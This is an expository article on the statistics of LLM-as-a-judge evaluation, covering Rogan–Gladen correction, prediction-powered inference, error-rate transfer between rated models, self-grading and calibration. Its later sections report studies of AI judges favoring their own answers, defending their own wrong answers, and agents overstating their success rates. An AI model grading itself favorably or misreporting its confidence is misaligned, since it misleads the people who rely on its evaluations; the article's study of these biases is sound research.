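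Model B's rated accuracy is almost 10 points lower, even though it is actually 5 points more accurate. The numbers are invented, but self-rating could plausibly have low specificity, because whatever led a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

Subtracting θ from the rated accuracy gives the bias, (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1). The bias is zero when θ equals (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). The rater inflates the figure when θ is below this threshold and deflates it when θ is above. The threshold for A's rater is 96%, so it would inflate the figure for almost any model. The threshold for B's rater is 67%, so B's figure, with θ at 75%, is about one percentage point too low.

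The formula can also be written as

rated accuracy = J·θ + (1 − q0), where J = q1 + q0 − 1

J is known as Youden's J, after a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests, although the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had published the same measure in 1884. It is 0.48 for A's rater and 0.85 for B's. If A's rater marked both models with the same error rates, the models would score 83.6% and 86.0%. Their order would be right, but the gap between them would shrink from 5 points to 2.4, which is 0.48 times 5. If J were 0, every model would get the same score.

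A rater that agrees with people at a high rate can still produce a heavily biased accuracy figure. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a rater's verdicts match the true ones at a rate r, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, for the range of accuracies that matters here. At 85% agreement, the estimate could be 15 points too high for one model and 15 too low for another, so only a true gap of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. To guarantee the order of models a few points apart, the rater must match the true verdicts about 99% of the time on each model.

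Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose one model's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the key for several better models, each of which gets right everything the first model gets right. Every model scores a point on those questions. On the rest, the key is wrong, so a model scores only by repeating the mistake. The best model repeats the fewest mistakes and therefore comes last. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly, but the ranking can still be badly wrong. The researchers found this when they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of a large multiple-choice test called MMLU, as the key for the ten leading models of July 2024.

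### Correcting the figure

Anyone who knows the rater's error rates can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (rated accuracy + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For model A it gives (0.836 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.48 = 0.70, the true value.

Suppose the developer of model A has never measured how well the model rates itself and uses the error rates of B's rater instead. The formula then gives (0.836 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 86.6%, which is further from the truth than the raw 83.6%. B's rater passes few wrong answers, so the formula counts most of A's passes as correct answers and adds an allowance for correct answers that the rater supposedly failed. Correcting B's score with A's error rates turns 73.8% into 49.5%.

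The calculation assumes that the rater's error rates are the same no matter whose output it marks. A team that measures its rater once and then applies the correction to every new model relies on this assumption, even if the rater and its instructions never change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states the assumption. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 pairs that people had also labelled. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, including some pairs of comments from two human reviewers. The calibration set had no pairs of that kind, and the paper calls the transfer to them "plausible but untested".

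A wrong correction can produce a reasonable-looking figure, such as 86.6%, or an obviously impossible one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) took the rater's error rates from a full set of items and used them to correct scores on easier subsets, and 30 of the corrected accuracies were above 100%. For 28 of them the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so a larger sample wouldn't have helped. In the recommender study, three of the four corrected rates for one catalog fell below zero because the specificity there was estimated from only three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) used a model to look for defects in the work of transaction agents, and the model reported none in a set where human reviewers had confirmed 23. The correction can't recover defects from a reported rate of 0%, and without human verdicts that rate puts no upper limit on the true rate.

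### What the correction costs in certainty

In practice the error rates come from a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs that both people and the rater have marked. Using a sample adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the Rogan–Gladen correction with a confidence interval that includes it. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the interval follows from this variance, where p is the rated accuracy:

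variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the rater marks, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set.

Suppose the rater marks 1,000 of model A's answers and people mark another 200, of which 140 are correct and 60 incorrect. The three terms in the brackets are about 0.00014, 0.00038 and 0.00007. Their sum divided by 0.48² is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.050, so the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 9.8 points. Nearly two thirds of the uncertainty comes from the 60 incorrect answers, because there are few of them and the rater's verdicts on them are right only about half the time. For this reason, Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample, followed by more human marking of whichever type of answer adds more to the interval's width.

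Having the rater mark more answers helps very little. Even with an unlimited number, the interval for A would be plus or minus 8.6 points, because only the first term shrinks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about its own version of the formula.

The 200 human verdicts alone put A's accuracy at 70%, plus or minus 6.4 points. That interval is narrower than the corrected one, so the developer would do better to ignore the rater. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least about 0.85 (J of at least 0.71) for the correction to do better than the human verdicts alone, even in the most favorable case, a true accuracy of 50%. B's rater is good enough, and the interval for B is plus or minus 5.1 points with the correction and 6.0 with human verdicts alone.

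They checked seven current raters using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. None of the seven was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so whether a rater is good enough also depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction by using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six older models wins in the Arena. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data, each time using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, while the average error of the corrected rates was close to zero. The intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality. Each model had its own calibration votes, so the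 experiment didn't test whether the rater's error rates carry over from one model to another.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference or PPI, uses the same data without estimating the rater's sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, refined it. For model A it works like this:

1. The rater marks 1,000 of A's answers and passes 83.6%.
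2. People and the rater both mark another 200 of A's answers, drawn at random. Suppose people pass 148 (74%) and the rater passes 171 (85.5%).
3. Plain PPI takes the difference on those 200 answers, 11.5 points, as the rater's bias and subtracts it from 83.6%. The estimate is 72.1%.
4. PPI++ starts from the human figure and moves it by a fraction λ of the difference between the rater's two figures: 74% + λ × (83.6% − 85.5%). With λ = 0 this is the human figure alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI.
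5. The data determine λ. It is the covariance of the human and model verdicts divided by the variance of the model's verdicts, and divided again by 1 + 200/1,000. If the rater's 171 passes include 145 of the 148 correct answers, λ is 0.62 and the estimate is 72.8%.

The rater passed a larger share of the 200 answers than of the other 1,000, so A probably did better on the 200 than it usually does, and PPI++ lowers the human figure accordingly. If the rater's verdicts carried no information, the covariance and λ would be zero, and PPI++ would leave the human figure unchanged. PPI++ is therefore almost never worse than human marking alone, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can be much worse.

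Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods in January 2026. Their variance formulas give the following 95% intervals for the two example models, with 1,000 answers marked by the rater alone and 200 marked by people as well:

| Method | Model A (J = 0.48) | Model B (J = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.0 points |
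| Rogan–Gladen | ±9.8 | ±5.1 |
| Plain PPI | ±5.8 | ±4.4 |
| PPI++ | ±5.3 | ±3.9 |

They proved that, in large samples of right-or-wrong verdicts, plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the rater is perfect. Rogan–Gladen's variance is larger because it uses the human verdicts only to estimate the rater's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how often the model is right. PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible, as do two other methods. One is maximum likelihood, which fits θ and both error rates to all the data at once. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version of maximum likelihood that constrains the rater's error rates.

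Rogan–Gladen intervals are widest relative to those of other methods when the rater is poor. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, so that J was 0.2, they were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 rated real Arena comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with three other models, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 for the best methods. Each calibration set contained only 41 to 49 human votes, but by the textbook formula, those votes alone give an interval of about 23 to 26 points. These raters, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, therefore saved no human work.

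PPI++ requires the human-marked answers to be a random sample of the outputs that the rater marks. Suppose A's calibration questions were harder than its test questions, so that A got only 50% of them right. With unchanged error rates, the rater would pass 74% of those answers, 24 points more than it should. Plain PPI would subtract that excess and put A's accuracy at 59.6% instead of 70%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 70%, because it needs only the rater's error rates to be the same on both sets of questions. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason, and in their simulations it was the only one of five estimators that stayed unbiased when the calibration set's accuracy differed from the test set's.

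### When error rates depend on the rated model

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when one calibration set serves two models. If model A's score is corrected with error rates measured on model B, the resulting bias is

bias = [θ_A·(J_A − J_B) − (q0_A − q0_B)] / J_B

For the example models, this is (0.70 × −0.37 + 0.40) / 0.85 = 0.166, the difference between 86.6% and 70%. Because the formula divides by J, a mismatch that would add 5 points with a nearly perfect rater adds 25 when J is 0.2. A different estimator can't avoid this. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction when it has to use another model's calibration set, because removing the bias then requires λ = 1/J.

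In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 points. In one series, J stayed at 0.3 for one model and rose step by step for the other. When the two J values differed by 0.3, the correction that used the same error rates for both models had a larger bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With PPI++ calibrated separately for each model, the intervals contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time.

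The test on real data compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 4 31B were the raters. They read each question and the model's reasoning, without its final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The answer key settled whether the model had in fact been right, so J can be calculated separately for each rated model:

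| Subject | Rater | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.142 | 0.184 | −0.042 (−0.152 to 0.071) |
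| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.393 | 0.486 | −0.094 (−0.212 to 0.026) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.446 | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.366 | 0.428 | −0.062 (−0.176 to 0.047) |

J is lower for Gemma 3 in every row, though only the biology differences are clearly distinguishable from zero. One rater comes from Gemma 3's own model family and the other from a different one, but both did much worse on Gemma 3's biology answers than on Qwen's. Choosing a rater from another company therefore wouldn't have solved this problem, though it may help when related models share mistakes.

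Part of the difference may arise because the raters judged the reasoning, while the key covered only the final letter. If a rater failed a right answer for thin reasoning, that counted as a rater's mistake. Both raters failed about 25% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers but less than 3% of Qwen's. Because of this mismatch, the J values are a poor guide to how well the raters can spot a wrong answer. They still show how far these verdicts can be trusted as a measure of accuracy, which the correction depends on.

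Gemma 3 was in fact the better model in biology, with 76.6% against 71.8%. The shared correction used human-style labels for Qwen's answers only, as a team might do if it had already calibrated its rater on an older model and wanted to assess a newcomer cheaply. The estimates of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points, were:

| Method (true lead: +4.8) | Rater: Mistral Large | Rater: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
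| Raw rated accuracies | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw scores already favored the wrong model. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B, and its intervals excluded the true value by a wide margin. With separate error rates, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead. Because J is so low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the calibration questions, a random third of the subject, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually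 well on those. The results come from a single split of the questions, so they don't show how often PPI++ would make this error.

A difference in J can decide a close comparison even when it isn't statistically significant. In biology, the intervals for the difference excluded zero, which would have warned a reader that the shared correction might fail. In math they included zero, and the correction still failed. The two models were practically tied, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, but the correction put it behind by 8.9 points with one rater and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. By Fiedler's formula, the small mismatch in error rates accounts for about 5 points of the error with Mistral Large as the rater.

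In law, Mistral Large put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72.3% when it was 33.4%, and Qwen's at 69.8% when it was 30.8%. Both estimates were more than twice the true figure, but the errors were so similar that the estimated gap between the models was 2.5 percentage points, close to the actual 2.6. An accurate comparison therefore doesn't show that the individual figures are accurate.

The same problem arises when one model answers under two conditions, as in Rodrigues's experiment with teams of agents. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then sent different follow-up messages to see which ones led the models to make things up. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a model had an overall F1 of 0.916 when checked against a separate model rater. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of harmless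 responses, depending on the message. These rates are rough because there were only 20 to 38 such responses per message. In the scorer's results, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of invented claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. When the separate rater marked the same 300 pairs of responses, the increase was 2.3 points and could have been zero.

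Crayton also tried the Rogan–Gladen correction on another comparison, with separate error rates for each message. The correction reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Direct marking by the separate rater gave a difference of 7.0. That rater was itself a model and no person checked its labels, so the experiment shows how far two automatic measures can differ, but not which is right.

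### How many human verdicts a rater can save

If every new model needs its own human verdicts, a rater is useful only if it reduces the number needed. Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on that reduction. Let ρ be the correlation between the rater's verdicts and the true ones, both counted as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. However many answers the rater marks, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human verdicts needed for a given precision by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). PPI++ reaches this limit when the rater marks a very large number of answers. For model A in the example, ρ² is 0.35, so 100 human verdicts combined with the rater's give at most the precision of 155 human verdicts alone.

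Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers raters that are no better than the model they rate. If the rater's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the rated model's true accuracy, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is therefore at most 2, and they conclude that such a rater can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by no more than half.

The theorem applies when the verdicts are right-or-wrong, the human-marked answers are a random sample of the rated model's own outputs, and the estimate is unbiased and does not rely on a model of which questions are hard. The researchers proved a similar limit for raters that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

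A rater that passes every answer agrees with the true verdicts exactly as often as the rated model is right. A rater that meets the theorem's condition on agreement therefore agrees with the truth no more often than one that doesn't read the answers. It can still be useful, because it may make different mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and a rater makes 100 mistakes, so that it agrees with the true verdicts 90% of the time. If the rater catches all the wrong answers and fails 100 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each human verdict counts for as much as 1.8 would without the rater. If it passes 50 wrong answers and fails 50 right ones, the factor is only 1.25. If its mistakes are to pass all 100 wrong answers, it has passed everything and saves no human verdicts.

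In experiments with 2024 models, the possible saving was usually well below the limit. On MMLU, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 rated Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the rater, it approached 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the rater's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly. Results may differ for newer models, but the theorem depends only on how the rater compares with the model it rates. A newly released model is often better than the available raters.

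Borrowing error rates from another model avoids the limit because it requires no new human verdicts, but it assumes that the rater treats both models alike, which was false for the biology answers. A sounder way is to give the rater an easier job than the rated model had. The limit rises as the rater makes fewer mistakes relative to the model. If it makes half as many, one human verdict can count for up to 4. A rater that only compares answers with a correct reference answer may well be that accurate, even if it couldn't have answered the questions itself.

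## When a model rates its own outputs

Papers use "self-evaluation" for at least four methods by which a model can rate its own answers without a reference answer, and results from different methods aren't interchangeable.

| Practice | Request to the model | Resulting number |
|---|---|---|
| Self-grading | Is this answer correct? | Share of answers that the model marks correct |
| Stated confidence | How likely is this answer to be correct? | Average stated probability |
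| Re-answering | The original question again | Share of second answers that match the first |
| Self-comparison | Which of these two answers is better? (One is the model's own.) | Share of comparisons that the model's own answer wins |

When a model grades its own outputs, the share it marks correct is its rated accuracy. Averaging the probabilities it assigns to its answers being correct can also give a good estimate of accuracy. A match rate measures consistency, and a win rate measures how the model performs against particular other models.

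### Agreement with one's own earlier answer

A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. If it answers 1,000 questions twice, and a program marks an answer correct when both attempts match, the model scores 100% whether it got 990 questions right or 10. This rating method has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0.

A model can check an answer by answering the question again and seeing whether the two answers match. Most models run with some randomness, so their answers vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer to one question 70% of the time and a particular wrong answer the other 30%. Two attempts will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the model gives the same wrong answer to another question every time, its attempts will always match, so that question does better on this check even though the model never gets it right. Re-answering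 can catch errors that change from one attempt to the next, such as guesses at a date, but not errors that repeat.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the errors that models repeat when asked the same question again. They took each model's most likely answer to a question, drew 15 more answers with some randomness, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They compared nine models ranging in size from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller models, or slightly more. Checking a model by asking it the same question again therefore misses a larger share of the errors in bigger models.

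The researchers then tested how well several methods separate correct answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A method based on disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This drop follows largely from the definition, because errors selected for never varying leave no disagreement to detect. When the models estimated whether their own answers were true, they scored 0.67 to 0.85 on the errors that varied and 0.53 to 0.75 on the self-consistent ones, a drop that doesn't follow from the definition. The study covered only four fairly small models, but the result suggests that asking a model to check its answer is least useful for the same errors that comparing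 repeated answers misses.

### Confidence that is right on average

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong because it is the same for all of them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore reports calibration alongside AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

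Converting such confidence into verdicts distorts the estimate. If a developer marks every answer that is more likely right than wrong as correct, this model scores 100%, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 70%.

In a less extreme case, a model states 80% confidence on 750 of 1,000 questions and gets 600 of them right. On the other 250 it states 40% and gets 100 right. It is still perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence is still 70%. But 150 of its 300 wrong answers carry 80% confidence, and its AUROC is only 0.68. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model with calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that reducing its error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. The paper describes that AUROC as consistent with the average in the literature.

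*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same separation in real models. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for confidence based on agreement between repeated answers. That difference could be chance, and the two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. But agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers with high and low confidence.

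Averaging works only if the confidence is calibrated, and for agents it often isn't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with average gaps of 0.24 to 0.66.

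Results also depend on when the model states its confidence. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 on mathematics, which is chance, when it stated its confidence before solving a problem, and 0.791 when it did so afterwards. The gains on factual recall were modest. For agents, Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, although the differences weren't always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration.

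### Why a high self-score isn't evidence of favoritism

Self-preference is a rater's tendency to favor its own output more than the output's quality warrants. It is hard to measure how much of the preference is warranted. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four models compare dictionary definitions, including their own, and reported a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. A gap that large could come from favoritism or from one model writing better definitions than the others.

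*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's votes for itself separately from how much it differed from other judges. Eight current models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored all eight answers and ranked them from best to worst, without seeing which model wrote each one. The main measure is the average rank that the seven other judges gave an answer, minus the rank given by the model that wrote it.

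| Model | Competing answers that it ranked below its own | Places gained compared with outside judges | Score compared with outside judges (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The win rate each model gave itself, taken alone, would make Claude Opus 5 look extremely biased and Qwen 3.8 27B modest. Opus nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Qwen usually ranked its own answer near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

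The sizes of these shifts are harder to compare than their directions. Outside judges ranked Opus at about 2.0 on average, so it could gain only about one place, and it gained nearly all of that. The outside judges also favored their own answers, which pushed everyone else's down. If all eight judges raised their own answers equally, each would have raised them by about 1.07 places, and the rest of the 1.22 would come from the other judges pushing those answers down. The larger uncertainty is whether the outside judges were right, because the doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had good reasons to disagree with the panel.

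A model can favor its own answers in a ranking without scoring them higher than outside judges do. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers very high but scored them 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, presumably because it generally scores strictly.

### Recognition and familiarity

An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, and each then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. In separate trials, the models had to identify the summary they had written, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy on this task above 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly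 it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same pattern.

The researchers didn't treat this correlation as proof of a cause. They also had no human verdicts on which summaries were better, and inferred self-preference by adding together the share of votes each model gave its own summaries. If two models judged the same pairs by the same standard, their shares would add up to 1, but the actual sums were higher. Each model therefore favored its own summaries more than the other model did, though the sums don't show which model was wrong. Position also strongly influenced the choices. When the summaries changed places, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

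In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) compared models' judgments with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also chose it 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 cases). When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 chose that answer only 42.5% of the time (118 of 278). The difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

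This measure treats every human vote as correct, which matters when the votes are so one-sided. If GPT-4's answer was really better in 2,100 of these 2,238 comparisons, and people chose the worse answer 7% of the time, they would vote against GPT-4 about 275 times, and 147 of those votes would be mistakes. A rater with no self-preference and a 5% error rate would agree with 95% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 47% of the votes against it, a difference of 0.48. The error rates are invented, but the example shows that ordinary human mistakes could account for most of the measured bias.

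Wataoka and colleagues attribute models' preference for their own answers to familiarity, which they measured by perplexity. A text has low perplexity for a model if the model assigns high probabilities to the words, as it usually does for text it wrote. They tested six older open models because GPT-4's perplexities weren't available. Four of them favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, to about the same extent whether or not they had written the answer. For those models, familiar wording seems to matter more than authorship. A model could therefore favor its own answers without recognizing them, and would also favor similar answers by others.

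### Tests with answers of known quality

Questions with checkable answers remove the doubt about human votes. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They focused on cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. A model's vote for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it isn't.

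A strong judge's votes for itself can be mostly legitimate even if it defends most of its mistakes. Suppose exactly one answer is right in each of 100 comparisons, the judge's own in 95 and the rival's in five. If the judge votes for itself in all 95 and in four of the five, 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, but it defends 80% of its mistakes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had similar rates on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. About 97% of its votes for itself were legitimate, but when only the rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Models that were better at a task were generally better judges of it, but on mathematics and factual questions they also defended their own mistakes more often.

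Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdicts of a panel of three other models as a gold standard. It measures bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. In a comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave them 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers, although comparing its rating with Llama's alone would suggest self-preference.

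By this measure, bias was far greater in small models. In Qwen2.5, it fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Having another model rewrite all the answers in one style also reduced bias, for instance from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. But the gold standard also has errors. On 100 comparisons that people also judged, the panel and the people chose the same answer 74% of the time. Their overall win rates for the stronger model were similar, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements canceled out.

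### Holding quality equal

Another approach is to compare only answers of about the same quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then judged pairs of equal answers that included its own, in both orders, and the researchers measured how often it chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a preselected answer both times when judging equal answers from two other models.

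Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored others' answers and three were close to zero. Some models therefore seem to be biased against their own answers.

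However, the standard for calling two answers "equal" is loose. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the difference allowed between two "equal" answers. If both scorers undervalued one model's answers, that model would look biased for correctly choosing them. As a check, human experts grouped answers by quality. On deliberately difficult cases, they agreed with the automatic classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

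In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, and then rate all the selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so they could not favor their own phrasing. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores, but nearly every judge rated the leading selections highly. After excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found a self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

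In a second experiment, adding labels brought a difference back. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those labeled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, however, showing the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. The two tests differ in several ways. Ansari and colleagues showed model names in a ranking, while Chae and colleagues used the words "your own selection" and showed one item at a time. A model may not connect its product name with itself, but "your own" is unambiguous.

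### The substitute author

None of these designs fully separates favoritism from poor judgment. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will sometimes vote for its own by mistake, just as it would for another model's. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the measured self-preference comes from such mistakes.

They start by splitting the bias in two. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, be its average probability of voting for itself when its answer is worse, and LSP the same probability when its answer is better. Then

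bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's answers are better in 60% of comparisons. It votes for its own answer with probability 0.9 when that answer is better and 0.4 when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and its unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.10, so the judge gives itself 70% of the votes when it deserves 60%. The formula is the same as the one for the bias in rated accuracy, with votes for oneself in place of verdicts of "correct".

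A judge with no preferences can have a large bias by this formula. If it picks winners by coin toss, both probabilities are 0.5. Its bias is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or +0.30, if its own answers should win 20% of comparisons, and −0.30 if they should win 80%. A coin toss would produce the smallest Qwen model's 41.7-point bias in *Beyond the Surface* if that model's answers should win 8.3% of comparisons.

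To control for this, the researchers took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer to the same question. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse, and had the judge compare that with the reference model's answer. Because the judge didn't write the substitute, its votes for the substitute show how often it picks the worse answer for reasons other than self-preference. Self-preference is the judge's probability of voting for its own inferior answer minus its probability of voting for the substitute. The researchers applied this test to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and the two teams led by researchers named Chen.

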